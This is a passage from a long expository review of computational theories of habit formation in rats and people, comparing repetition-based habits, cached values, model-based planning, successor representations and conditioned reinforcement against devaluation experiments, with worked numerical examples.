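|---|---|---|---|
| 100 presses | 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.89 | 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.19 | 79% |
| 500 presses | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 | 10% |

The habit controller promotes pressing in both rats. The rat with less practice presses less, mainly because most of its drive to press still came from wanting the food.

### What the simulations reproduce

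Miller and his co-authors ran the model through simulated versions of the standard experiments. It reproduced resistance to devaluation in the way just described, and resistance to contingency degradation in a similar way. If free pellets arrive whether or not the animal presses, the goal-directed controller learns that pressing gains nothing. The habit controller has no information about pellets, so its strengths stay high, and a simulated animal with enough training keeps pressing.

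To simulate schedules of reward, they extended the model so that the animal chose a rate of pressing instead of a single press. Suppose a rat is equally likely to press 20 or 40 times a minute. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in 20, the rat earns one pellet a minute at the slower rate and two at the faster, which gives a *g* of 0.5. On a one-minute interval schedule, it earns almost the same at either rate, and *g* is only about 0.01. The arbiter therefore gives the habit controller more weight on the interval schedule, where experimenters have generally found habits easier to produce.

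The model also offers an explanation of *perseveration*, the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices regardless of how those choices turned out, because every choice adds a little to the habit strength of the chosen option. At a learning rate of 0.01, however, one choice adds at most 0.01, which would hardly show. A rate of 0.2 would produce visible repetition from one choice to the next, but it would also raise the habit strength of a lever press to 0.93 after only 12 presses. Perseveration and slow habits may therefore need different learning rates, or be different things. *Multi-plasticities: Distinguishing context-specific habits from complex perseverations* (2023) describes a long history of researchers linking the two and disagreeing over which one they were seeing.

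In another simulation, action A earned reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials the probabilities reversed. The goal-directed controller soon favoured B, while the habit controller kept favouring A until the simulated animal had chosen B consistently for some time.

This simulation also shows how a system that ignores reward could acquire useful habits. The habit controller learns from every action, including those the goal-directed controller selected. In their chapter, Miller and colleagues describe behaviour as being "passed on" from the goal-directed controller to the habit controller. Reward matters at the start because it determines what the animal repeats.

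The habit controller cannot correct itself. If a rat keeps pressing after the pellets stop, each unrewarded press maintains or strengthens the habit. The habit weakens only when the animal does something else in the same situation, which happens either by chance or because of the goal-directed controller.

### Does repetition build habits without reward?

Reproducing known results in a simulation is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. When the model appeared, the University of Warwick's *Train the brain* (2019) described experiments with people as the next stage. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) ran probably the most direct test, reported in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They committed to the design before collecting the data.

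In the unrewarded task, two abstract figures appeared on a screen and a blue frame told the participant which one to select. With one pair of figures, the frame marked the same figure on 80 percent of trials. With the other pair, it marked each figure on 50 percent of trials. Participants had half a second to respond and saw the same neutral feedback whichever figure they selected. They did 600 trials with each pair over five days, then chose freely between the figures, again within half a second.

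A second task separated repetition from reward while still paying people. Each picture was worth a fixed number of points. In each session, one 5-point picture appeared 30 times beside a 3-point picture and ten times beside a 7-point one. Another 5-point picture appeared mostly beside the 7-point one. Anyone trying to earn points would therefore choose the first 5-point picture about three times as often as the second. The screen always showed what both options were worth, so participants had as much chance to learn the value of the picture they seldom chose. After five days, they had to choose between the two 5-point pictures.

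Choosing a figure often in training led to a stronger preference for it at test, and Nebe and colleagues concluded that habits may arise without external reinforcement. Familiarity alone can't easily explain the effect of the unrewarded task, because both figures in a pair appeared equally often.

It's less clear that repetition produced a response without value. The researchers raised the possibility that choosing something often makes people value it more. A participant who picks a figure because she has come to like it is acting on a value, even if no reward created it. Following the blue frame correctly could also be mildly satisfying. The test measured preference between options and had no outcome that the researchers could devalue. Their measures of repetition had little relation to the older measures of habit, so the effect of repetition may be real but different from the persistence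 of an overtrained rat.

Tasks with time pressure also support this view, but less directly. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people had 600 milliseconds to respond, and models in which habit strength grew with repetition fitted their choices better than models in which it did not. According to one of the models, at least half the participants also adjusted the habit's influence depending on whether it helped or hindered their current goal. Collingwood reanalysed an earlier experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people with several days' practice made more habitual errors after the correct responses changed, mainly when they had to answer quickly. In the reanalysis, action prediction errors described most participants' behaviour better than reward prediction errors did.

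Collingwood also compared how well the two kinds of error matched dopamine recordings from mice. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is best known for signalling errors in the prediction of reward. Action prediction errors matched the recordings better in the tail of the striatum, the back of a brain structure involved in selecting actions. This makes a repetition signal biologically plausible, but it doesn't show that the signal is enough to make a rat press for food it no longer wants.

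Repetition and reward might well work together. Pauli's *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* describes habit strength as the combined result of reinforcement learning and Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two cells strengthens when both are active together. Nebe's experiments are compatible with this, since showing that repetition can strengthen a response doesn't rule out that reward can too.

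### Long training without a habit

A theory that counted only repetitions could not explain why many overtrained animals stay goal-directed. At the illustrative learning rate, a thousand presses in the same situation bring habit strength to almost exactly 1. If behaviour is still sensitive to devaluation after that, the arbiter or competing actions must explain it.

The model accounts well for choices between foods. A rat that works equally often on two levers develops equally strong habits for both, so habit favours neither lever when the rat chooses between them. Its preference then depends only on the value of each food, however much it has practised.

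Vandaele and colleagues found that rats formed habits quickly when a lever slid into the chamber, which also fits this view. A rat that presses nearly every time the lever arrives repeats the same response in the same situation. After 390 arrivals, the most that six sessions allowed, the illustrative rule gives a strength of 0.98. The value of *g* also becomes small, even though pressing and reward are perfectly connected, because the rat rarely does anything else. When the lever is always present, the rat also spends time grooming and exploring in front of it, so pressing is less consistent.

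Bouton's results with tones are harder for the model to explain. Rats formed a habit when they could earn a pellet in every tone, but not when they could earn one in only half the tones. In the model, halving the average reward halves the difference in value between pressing and not pressing. All else being equal, this lowers *g* and gives the habit controller more weight, so the rats with uncertain reward should have been more habitual.

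The model could still give the right order if uncertain reward made pressing less regular. For example, if rats with uncertain reward pressed on 90 percent of occasions and rats with certain reward on 99 percent, *g* would be 0.15 for uncertain reward and 0.10 for certain reward. But this is an extra assumption that would have to be checked against the rats' actual pressing.

This flexibility is the model's main weakness. Its seven adjustable numbers (three constants in the arbiter, two learning rates and two scaling constants) let it fit both habits and their absence after long training. The model would be more persuasive if constants fitted to one experiment correctly predicted the result of another.

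Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, argue that the arbiter isn't necessary. In their model, habits and goals both feed into a single decision that develops over time. This is simpler, but it removes the arbiter that Miller and his co-authors use to explain why some schedules produce habits and others don't. The claim that habits store no value doesn't depend on whether an arbiter is needed.

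### Can choosing a goal become a habit?

A habit need not be a particular movement. *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) defines habits as responses that a familiar context triggers without a goal in between. Someone who exercises every day after work seems not to fit this definition, because she pursues the same goal each evening without reconsidering it. Her movements can change, and she might find a new route to the gym when the road is closed.

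Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested whether reward can create such *goal habits*. Their 86 participants looked at moving, coloured shapes, and a symbol in the middle told them whether to judge colour, shape or direction of motion. They answered with the same two keys under all three rules. The researchers chose one rule for each participant and rewarded 85 percent of correct answers under it, compared with 15 percent under the other two. Because the keys and shapes were the same for every rule, any lasting advantage would be tied to the rule rather than to a movement.

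After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing that they could no longer earn anything. They still did better with the rule that had earned rewards. Their odds of a correct answer were about 15 percent higher than under the other rules, and they responded 1.7 percent faster. Further analysis suggested that they began applying the rule sooner and used the relevant evidence more efficiently.

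A habit should also interfere with alternatives, but the evidence for this was much weaker. While rewards were available, people were slightly slower at a low-reward rule when it alternated with the high-reward one. This slowing disappeared in the test without rewards. During the reward phase, people were also no slower to switch away from the high-reward rule than to switch between the other two. The researchers found lasting improvement without a lasting loss of flexibility, though they acknowledge that some of their comparisons may have been too insensitive to detect small effects.

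The experiment's results are hard to explain by repetition alone. Participants practised all three rules equally often, so the habit rule would give all three the same strength. One rule differed from the others only in reward. Reward may have made people concentrate harder and so learn more from the same amount of practice, though the researchers found no sign that perceptual learning differed between the rules.

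The symbol also told participants which goal to pursue on every trial, so the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal more than whether they would choose it. A more direct test of goal habits would let people pick their own rule after the rewards had stopped. People with a goal habit should keep picking the rule that had been rewarded, even when another rule had become more useful.

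## The view that a habit is a stored value that is out of date

An overtrained rat might keep pressing a lever because it still assigns pressing the value it learned before the food became repulsive. On this view, a habit depends on a cached value, a running estimate of past reward that changes only when the rat presses.

This view uses a single quantity, the stored value, to explain both why overtrained pressing survives devaluation and why it declines when the food stops coming. That is a clear advantage over the idea that habits contain no value. The repetition model needs a second controller to explain the decline, because in that model each unrewarded press maintains the habit.

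Suppose a press has a stored value of 1 and the rat learns by the prediction-error rule with a learning rate of 0.1. The value stays at 1 while the experimenter makes the pellets repulsive, because the rat isn't pressing. In the test, presses produce no pellets, so each one lowers the value by a tenth, to 0.9, then 0.81, and after ten presses to 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The value would fall at this rate whether or not the rat had an aversion to the pellets, so rats with the aversion and rats without it would go on pressing about equally.

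### Looking ahead or using a stored value

Daw, Niv and Dayan gave the best-known version of this account in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), proposing that animals estimate the value of an action in two ways at once.

A *model-based* system represents what each action leads to and works forward to calculate the action's value. For a lever press, it combines the facts that pressing delivers a pellet to the food tray (the "magazine") and that going to the tray gets the pellet with the pellet's current value. If the pellet becomes repulsive, the next calculation includes the change. A *model-free* system stores only a value for each action in each situation. Using a stored value takes almost no effort, while working forward through many possible futures is slow and prone to error.

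Each system also estimates its own uncertainty, measured as the variance of its value estimate. For each action, the animal uses the value from the less uncertain system. Its chance of pressing then depends on how that value compares with the values of its other options.

The model-based system has the advantage early on because it makes better use of limited experience. Once it has learned that a press delivers a pellet and that the pellet is good, it can combine the two facts immediately. The model-free system learns the value of pressing from its own stored value for the next step, a method called *bootstrapping*. Suppose the stored values of pressing and of going to the tray both start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and the pellet is worth 1. The first pellet raises the value of going to the tray to 0.1 but leaves the value of pressing at 0, because the next step still had no value at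 the time of the press. The second trial raises the value of pressing to only 0.01.

With more training, the stored values become reliable and this disadvantage shrinks. But the model-based system still has to search forward every time, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error. More experience doesn't remove that error. Eventually the stored value of pressing becomes less uncertain than the value the search produces, and the animal starts to rely on the stored value.

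A simplified version of the rule makes the changeover easier to follow. Let *v* be the uncertainty that comes from limited experience. Suppose the model-free system makes half as good use of its experience, so its uncertainty is 2*v*, and that searching adds 0.01 to the model-based system's uncertainty. The stored value then takes control when

2*v* < *v* + 0.01

which means when *v* is below 0.01. If a press pays with probability *p* and the rat has *n* relevant trials to learn from, *v* is roughly *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*. The theory also assumes that the task might change, so old trials gradually stop counting. In this illustration, *n* never rises above 20.

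| Training | *v* | Model-free uncertainty | Model-based uncertainty | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 90% of the time, 5 relevant trials | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.028 | Model-based |
| Reward 90% of the time, 20 relevant trials | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 0.0145 | Model-free |
| Reward 50% of the time, 20 relevant trials | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0225 | Model-based |

The last row resembles Bouton's finding that rats formed a habit when a pellet was available with every tone but not when one was available with only half of them. This result was hard to explain with the repetition model. Here it follows because an unreliable reward is difficult to estimate, although different numbers could put the model-free system in control in all three rows.

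### How well uncertainty explains the experiments

In simulations by Daw and colleagues, lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation with training, as it did in Adams's rats. When the simulated animal had two actions for two different foods, its experience was spread over more possibilities, so the stored values stayed relatively uncertain and pressing remained sensitive to devaluation.

The theory also predicts that actions close to the food resist becoming habits, because the animal can evaluate them with a shorter search. An experiment by Killcross and Coutureau provides some evidence for this. Overtrained rats kept pressing the lever for a devalued food but visited the tray less often. This evidence is weaker than the lever results, because the drop in visits was significant only when the researchers combined the ordinary rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

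Other brain lesions suggest that the two systems run side by side. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, learn to press fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Cutting the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum also prevents habits. This finding would fit a cached value trained by reward prediction errors, but Collingwood's results suggest that dopamine could also train a habit built by repetition.

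Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, use the same theory to reinterpret Balleine's full rats, which kept pressing until they had tasted the food while full. On the usual account, the rats hadn't yet learned that the food was worth less to them when full. Daw and colleagues suggest that the model-based system already gave the food a lower value, but its estimate of how much lower was uncertain, so the stored value controlled the rats' behavior. Tasting the food removed the uncertainty and returned control to the model-based system. If they are right, rats with a disabled habit system should press less when full even before tasting the food, whereas the usual account predicts that they would still need to taste it first.

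The theory does not easily explain the effects of reward schedules, because it treats behaviour as separate choices, while a rat in most of these experiments can press the lever whenever it likes. Daw and colleagues concede that Dickinson's older theory better explains why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. The theory also does not easily explain the rats that worked for alcohol for 100 or more sessions, since long practice on one lever should favour the stored value.

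### When looking ahead is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that in the 2005 model the animal searches ahead on every trial, even when it then acts on the stored value. Practice would therefore never make the animal decide faster. But rats often pause at a maze junction and look back and forth between the arms, and they do this less as they learn the maze.

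In their model, the animal first asks whether searching could pay for itself. The benefit is the *value of perfect information*, the average improvement in its choice if it knew exactly what an action was worth. The cost is the reward it could have earned in the meantime:

cost = average reward per second × seconds spent looking ahead

Suppose the model-free system estimates that pressing is worth either 0.2 or 1, with equal probability, and that grooming is worth 0.4. Pressing is worth 0.6 on average, so the rat would press. If it learned that pressing is worth only 0.2, it would groom instead and gain 0.2. If it learned that pressing is worth 1, it would still press and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, 0.1. A rat that gets 0.02 of reward a second and needs two seconds to look ahead would forgo 0.04, which is less than 0.1, so it should look ahead.

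After more training, the estimate might narrow to between 0.9 and 1. Grooming can't be the better choice anywhere in that range, so looking ahead brings no expected gain and the rat presses straight away. This calculation is mistaken because it uses stored values, which don't reflect the illness.

Keramati and colleagues simulated a food worth 1 that later became worth −1. After 40 training trials, pressing fell immediately to 50 percent of choices between the two options. After 240 trials, pressing didn't change at first. The simulated animals had stopped looking ahead after almost 100 trials.

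During the test without food, however, the average reward gradually fell to zero, so the animals lost less reward by taking time to decide. The stored values of the two options also moved closer together. The animals then began to look ahead again, and only after that they pressed less. A response that was insensitive at the start of a test could therefore become goal-directed before the end, so there is reason to report pressing minute by minute.

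This model also helps explain why rats formed habits when food was available every 15 seconds on average but not when it was available every 90 seconds, which is the opposite of what Dickinson's theory predicts. If looking ahead takes a second, a rat loses about 0.067 pellets each time it does so on the richer schedule and 0.011 on the leaner one, so it has more reason to rely on habit on the richer schedule.

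When two levers are available together, the predictions depend on how the foods compare. If the foods are about equally good, the stored values stay close and looking ahead remains worthwhile. This fits the experiments with two foods, in which overtrained rats made goal-directed choices. If one food is much better, Keramati and colleagues predict a habit, as Dickinson's theory does, while the uncertainty model predicts goal-directed choice. When both levers give the same food, Keramati's model predicts that rats will stay goal-directed. Holland's rats formed habits when two responses earned the same food, but he trained the responses in separate sessions, so the rats never had to choose between them.

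### Separating a stored value from a habit without value

Devaluing the food and then testing without it can't distinguish a cached value from a habit built by repetition, because devaluation alone changes neither. The two accounts predict different results if presses in the test deliver the repulsive pellets.

If the pellet has a value of −1 and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the first press lowers the stored value from 1 to 0.8, because the error is −2. The second press lowers it to 0.62 and the third to 0.46. The table compares this with unrewarded pressing and with a repetition habit that starts at 0.99 and has a learning rate of 0.01.

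| Presses since devaluation | Cached value, no pellets | Cached value, repulsive pellets | Repetition strength, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 0.99 |

A cached value falls twice as fast when the pellets arrive as when they don't, and it drops below zero on the seventh press instead of only approaching zero. Repetition strength doesn't fall in either case. The goal-directed controller in that model already represents that pressing produces a pellet the rat dislikes, so delivering the pellet adds little information.

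A direct test would be to overtrain rats, devalue the food and then compare the first few presses of rats that get the pellets with those of rats that get nothing. If both groups slowed at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against a cached value. If the rats that got pellets slowed faster, the result would be harder to interpret, because the bad taste might have prompted them to think about the consequences, which would make the goal-directed system responsible for the slowing.

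Thorndike's bond between situation and response would also weaken quickly if bad outcomes could reverse the strengthening that good ones produced. Daw and colleagues discuss a similar learning system, the *actor-critic*, in which a *critic* stores how much reward to expect from each situation and a *policy* stores which actions to favour. Prediction errors train both, but only the policy determines the action. In such a system, stored values build the habit, but the animal need not consult them when it acts.

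The second difference between the accounts is the role of reward size. With enough practice, a cached value settles at the average reward per press, so it doubles if the pellet's value doubles and halves if only half the presses are rewarded. Repetition strength, by contrast, depends only on how regularly the animal presses.

To compare the cached-value and repetition accounts, an experimenter could have two groups of rats press a lever the same number of times, and equally regularly, but reward one group with better food. The cached-value account predicts that this group will press more after devaluation, while the repetition account predicts no difference. Rats usually press more for better food, so matching the practice would take some care. Presenting the lever for one press at a time would help.

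Two experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether habits depend on value or repetition. Ballard's participants practised three rules equally often and kept a small advantage on the rule that had earned the most reward, which suggests that value plays a role. Nebe's participants came to prefer a 5-point picture they had chosen often over one they had chosen rarely, which seems to favour repetition.

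But a stored value could also produce Nebe's result if it had not yet reached the true value. Suppose two pictures were each worth 5, and people chose one 50 times and the other 150 times. At a learning rate of 0.1, both stored values would end up almost exactly at 5, so people would have no reason to prefer either picture. At a rate of 0.01, the stored values would be about 2.0 for the first picture and 3.9 for the second. Such slow learning is less plausible because participants could see the true values on the screen throughout, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. Nebe's unrewarded task is better evidence that repetition matters, because neither figure ever earned anything.

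In *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior*, Niv, Dayan and Joel trained hungry rats for 15 sessions to press for sugar water. They then made some of the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested pressing without reward. The thirsty rats pressed less than the hungry ones, even though both groups drank the same amount of sugar water when it was freely available.

In a second experiment, the rats had enough food and water during training, and some worked for sugar water and others for dry sugar pellets. Making them thirsty increased how much sugar water they drank but not how many pellets they ate. It didn't change how much either group pressed the lever. Niv and colleagues concluded that hunger and thirst affect overtrained pressing by changing how driven the animal is overall and by making its present condition more or less like the one it trained in. They found no sign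 that the rats took account of which reward the lever gave.

Both a cached value and a value-free habit would behave like this, since neither contains a record of the reward. The groups were also small, with six hungry and seven thirsty rats in the first experiment. Still, the fall in pressing in that experiment shows that a change in bodily state can weaken an overtrained response even when the reward is as attractive as before. An experimenter who devalues food by feeding rats until they are full could mistake this effect for sensitivity to the food's value.

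### Storing future states apart from their rewards

A stored prediction doesn't have to go out of date when a reward loses its value. The *successor representation* stores how often the animal can expect to reach each future state, with later visits counting for less, and keeps the reward in each state separately. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give its value as a sum over future states:

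value = sum of (expected visits to each state × reward in that state)

Suppose pressing the lever leads to 0.9 expected visits to the pellet and the pellet is worth 1. Pressing is then worth 0.9. If illness changes the pellet's value to −1, the value of pressing becomes −0.9 with no further experience of the lever. An animal using this method would pass the devaluation test without searching ahead.

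It would do worse if the action came to lead somewhere else, because its expected visits would not change until it had gone through the new sequence from the start. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and her co-authors that tested the two kinds of change separately. People learned that one starting picture led through a second picture to $10, and that another led through a different second picture to $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, which had changed. In some cases the two rewards had switched places, and in others each second picture now led to the other's ending. Both changes made the starting picture that had led to $1 the better choice.

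A learner with cached values of the starting pictures would adjust to neither change, while one that searched ahead would adjust to both. A learner with a successor representation would adjust only to the change in rewards. People adjusted to both kinds of change but did significantly better when the rewards had switched than when the sequences had. Momennejad's group concluded that people combine the successor representation with some looking ahead. A further experiment made it unlikely that the difference arose just because people learn about rewards faster than about sequences.

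Overtrained rats that remain sensitive to devaluation could be using a successor representation, which stores predictions of the pellet, and applying the pellet's current value to those predictions, rather than working out the consequences of each press. A successor representation can't explain why other rats keep pressing after devaluation, unless they have stopped using it or lost their record of which food the lever gives. A cached value goes out of date because it combines the likelihood of an outcome with how good the outcome was.

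### A planner that ignores the devaluation

Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, raise a more basic objection to treating persistence as a sign of a stored value. They simulated an animal that always looks ahead and has no cached values or repetition habits, and it still kept pressing for devalued food.

The simulated animal assumes that different rules may apply in different situations. It infers which situation it is in from cues such as the chamber and the lever, and from what happens after each action. If it infers that the pellets that made it ill belong to a separate situation, it still expects the lever to bring good food, so it presses.

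In the simulations, a good pellet was worth 1 and illness −3. After 30 training trials, the animal mostly attributed the illness to the situation it already knew, and pressed less in the test. After 60 trials, it attributed more of the illness to a new situation and kept pressing, so overtraining produced what looks like a habit. This happens because a pellet that causes illness is more surprising after a longer history of good pellets, which gives the animal more reason to infer that the situation is new.

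Garrett and colleagues found no significant difference in pressing between simulated animals with and without the aversion after 60 trials (*p* = 0.16). But whether a difference reaches significance depends on how many animals the researchers choose to simulate, in this case 20 per group. The more useful finding is that the effect of the aversion was significantly smaller after 60 trials than after 30.

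Their account also casts doubt on the usual check for an aversion, which is whether the rat refuses the food. A rat may refuse a pellet from a bowl without expecting the lever to deliver a bad one. The simulated animals refused the pellets after both short and long training, but those with long training still pressed for them. The food test had no lever, so it looked more like the situation in which the pellets had caused illness. Bouton's laboratory found that real rats that had become ill in a different chamber also refused the pellets but did not press less for them.

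This explanation works less well for other procedures. A rat that is full during the test should be able to take its fullness into account. And if pressing stopped producing food, a rat that attributed the change to a new situation should press less, because it would have no reason to expect food from the lever there. Garrett and colleagues think real animals probably use stored values and value-free habits as well.

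Delivering the devalued pellets during the test could help here too. A cached value would fall in steps, to 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46. A rat that had associated the bad pellets with another situation might stop much more abruptly, because one bad pellet at the lever could be enough for it to infer that the other situation had returned. Researchers would have to look at individual rats to see this, since the group average would still decline smoothly if each rat stopped suddenly but after a different number of presses.

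## The view that stimuli carry the value, and lose it without reward

A stored value can belong to a stimulus as well as to an action. When a rat presses a lever, the feeder usually clicks before food drops into the tray. If the click has become a conditioned reinforcer, the rat is working partly for the click. On this view, the stimuli around an action sustain it, and they keep their value only as long as reward continues to follow them.

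This view explains how food can strengthen an action that the animal took several steps earlier, because each step leads to a stimulus that already has some value. It also explains how an animal can learn a new action without getting food for it.

### How a click can stand in for food

*Temporal-difference learning* extends the prediction-error rule by adding the value of whatever comes next:

error = reward + *γ* × value of next state − value of present state

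A *state* is the situation the animal is in, such as hearing the click. The *discount factor*, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

Suppose the click is worth 1 after long training, *γ* is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The experimenter hangs a chain in the chamber, and the rat pulls it for the first time. The click sounds, but no food comes. The rat expected nothing, so the error is

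0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9

A pellet worth 0.9 would have produced the same error. By this rule, the click strengthens chain pulling just as food would.

When the click ends, there is still no food, and the next state is worth nothing. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which lowers the value of the click from 1 to 0.9. The click loses value in the same way as an unrewarded press, so after *n* clicks it is worth 0.9^*n*. After 22 clicks it is worth 0.098.

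Each pull of the chain therefore reduces the value that makes pulling worthwhile. The table shows how both values change, assuming that every pull produces a click and that the learning rate is the same for both.

| Pulls so far | Value of the click | Value of pulling the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

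The value of pulling rises for about ten pulls and then falls. By the 22nd pull it is about twice the value of the click, because it follows the click's value with a delay. An animal could therefore keep making a response it learned to get a stimulus after the stimulus has lost its value, though not for long.

### A stimulus needs something valuable behind it

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum provide some of the best evidence for this account in *Preconditioned cues have no value*. They first played 22 rats a pair of sounds, one just after the other, 12 times without food. Over the next four days, they followed the second sound with sugar pellets. The rats then began going to the food tray when they heard the first sound, so they had evidently connected it to the pellets through the second sound. But they pressed a lever that produced the first sound no more than a lever that produced a control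 sound, although they did press for the second sound.

The experimenters reversed the order for another 15 rats, pairing the second sound with food before playing the two sounds together. These rats pressed about equally for both sounds.

The temporal-difference rule predicts this difference. When the rats heard the sounds together before any food, the second sound had no value, so there was no error and the first sound gained no value. The second sound gained value later, but the first sound was absent then, so the first sound's value didn't change. When the second sound was paired with food first, it already had value when it followed the first sound. With the numbers used above, 12 pairings would raise the first sound's value to 0.34 and lower the second's to 0.28, which is consistent with roughly equal pressing. A different learning rate would give a less even result.

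The analysis pooled presses for the two sounds, which weakens the evidence from the reversed order. A reviewer whose comments accompany *Preconditioned cues have no value* objected to this kind of pooling because a strong effect of the sound that came with food could look like an effect of both sounds.

In *Orbitofrontal inactivation impairs reversal of Pavlovian learning*, Burke, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) used rats that had learned that one 30-second sound ended with three food pellets and another brought nothing. The experimenters then swapped the sounds' outcomes. In each of five daily sessions, the rats heard the old food sound eight times without food. Eight rats with normal brain function spent less and less time at the food cup during this sound. From the third session on, they spent significantly more time there during the sound that now brought food. At a learning rate of 0.1,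 the old sound's value would be 0.43 after one session, 0.08 after three and about 0.01 after all five.

The missing food was apparently enough to make the rats lose interest in the old sound, even without a better sound to replace it. In six other rats, the experimenters used drugs to shut down the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These rats learned much less about the new food sound, yet their response to the old one declined at the normal rate.

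This experiment measured how much the rats expected food, not how hard they would work for the sound. These can differ, as they did in the rats that went to the tray when they heard the sound but wouldn't press to hear it. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about how fast a conditioned reinforcer fades.

### Stimuli that keep their value after the food loses it

If a stimulus were only as attractive as the food it predicts, making the food repulsive should immediately make the stimulus unattractive. In 1975, Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla published experiments comparing two ways of devaluing food after *second-order conditioning*, in which a stimulus gains its effect by being paired with another stimulus instead of with food.

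In such an experiment, as Rigoli describes it, a light comes before food until the animals react to the light. A tone then comes before the light, without food, until they react to the tone too. The experimenters then devalue the food by letting the animals eat their fill or making them ill. The animals stop reacting to the light but continue to react to the tone.

This seems backwards, since the tone got all its power from the light. But the tone was never paired with food, so it may not bring any particular food to mind. A cached value for the tone, learned when the light was still attractive, would not change when the food's value did.

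Experiments with electric shock show the same independence. Rats learned to fear one stimulus because it came before a shock, and a second because it came before the first. The experimenters then presented the first stimulus without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the rats still reacted to the second. A stimulus can therefore keep its effect for a time after the stimulus it was paired with has lost its own.

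These experiments measured reactions. Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether animals will work for a second-order stimulus after the food linked to it has lost value. Parkinson and colleagues found that rats did work for a stimulus after devaluation, but that stimulus had been paired directly with sugar water.

Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got a similar result with 11 rats. A 30-second cue ended with flavoured pellets. The researchers then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets. For the test, they removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a chain. One produced one second of the food cue after every two responses on average, and the other produced a control cue. The rats responded more for the food cue (*p* = 0.043), with no significant difference between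 rats with and without the aversion.

With so few rats, the experiment can't rule out that the cue lost some of its power. But devaluation also made no significant difference in 12 other rats, whose preference for the food cue grew over three half-hour sessions without any food. If the cue simply lost its power without food, we would expect that preference to shrink. The researchers measured preference as a share of all responses, however, so it could have grown even if the rats were responding less overall. One second of the cue may also do less to extinguish its power than the full 30 seconds the rats had heard in training. A real cue may therefore keep its power for many more than 22 presentations.

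The same experiment included 12 rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a part of the brain that links stimuli to rewards. In some of them, the damage extended into a neighbouring region. These rats learned to expect food from the cue as well as other rats did, but they never came to prefer the response that produced the cue. If expecting food and working for a cue depend on partly different processes, this could help explain why devaluing the food can stop animals reacting to a cue for it without stopping them working for that cue.

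### A particular food or a general value

A cue paired with banana pellets might bring the pellets to mind, in which case it should be only as attractive as they are now. Or it might have become attractive in a general way, not tied to any particular food. Burke's group tried to make cues of each kind.

They relied on *blocking*. If a light already predicts food perfectly and a tone begins to accompany the light, there is no prediction error, so the animal learns little about the tone. In their version, *transreinforcer blocking*, the flavour of the food changed when the tone was added. For example, a light that had always come with grape pellets might now appear with a tone and be followed by banana pellets. The rats liked both flavours equally, so the food was as good as they expected and the tone should have gained no general value. But the banana flavour was a surprise, so the rats could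 still learn that the tone meant banana.

The five rats trained this way worked about as hard for the flavour cue as for a normally trained cue. They worked less hard for a tone that had been blocked in the ordinary way. Burke and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which making the pellets repulsive completely stopped rats from working for the flavour cue.

These results suggest that a conditioned reinforcer can keep its power after devaluation when it has general value, but not when its power depends on a specific food. A normally trained cue has both kinds of value, but they did not appear to add together. If they had, rats should have worked harder for a normal cue than for a flavour cue, and devaluation should have weakened the normal cue. The researchers found neither effect. Either kind of value may be enough by itself, or the groups may have been too small to show these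 effects.

The flavour cue also complicates the experiment with pairs of sounds. Sharpe and colleagues treat working for a cue as a test of whether it has a cached value of its own. But rats worked for the flavour cue, which should have had little or no cached value, because it brought a wanted food to mind. The sound that rats wouldn't press for also made them look for food, so it is unclear why they didn't work for it too, a question the reviewers also raised. The researchers speculate that a cue may need to have been paired directly with something that was valuable at the time.

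### A chain of two responses

Getting food often takes an animal several actions, and devaluation may not affect them all equally. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to make two responses in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to pull the chain first. After 15 sessions with water as the reward and one with no reward, the rats had one session in which the sequence earned sugar water. By then they had learned the order, and were most likely to make the second response within two seconds of the first.

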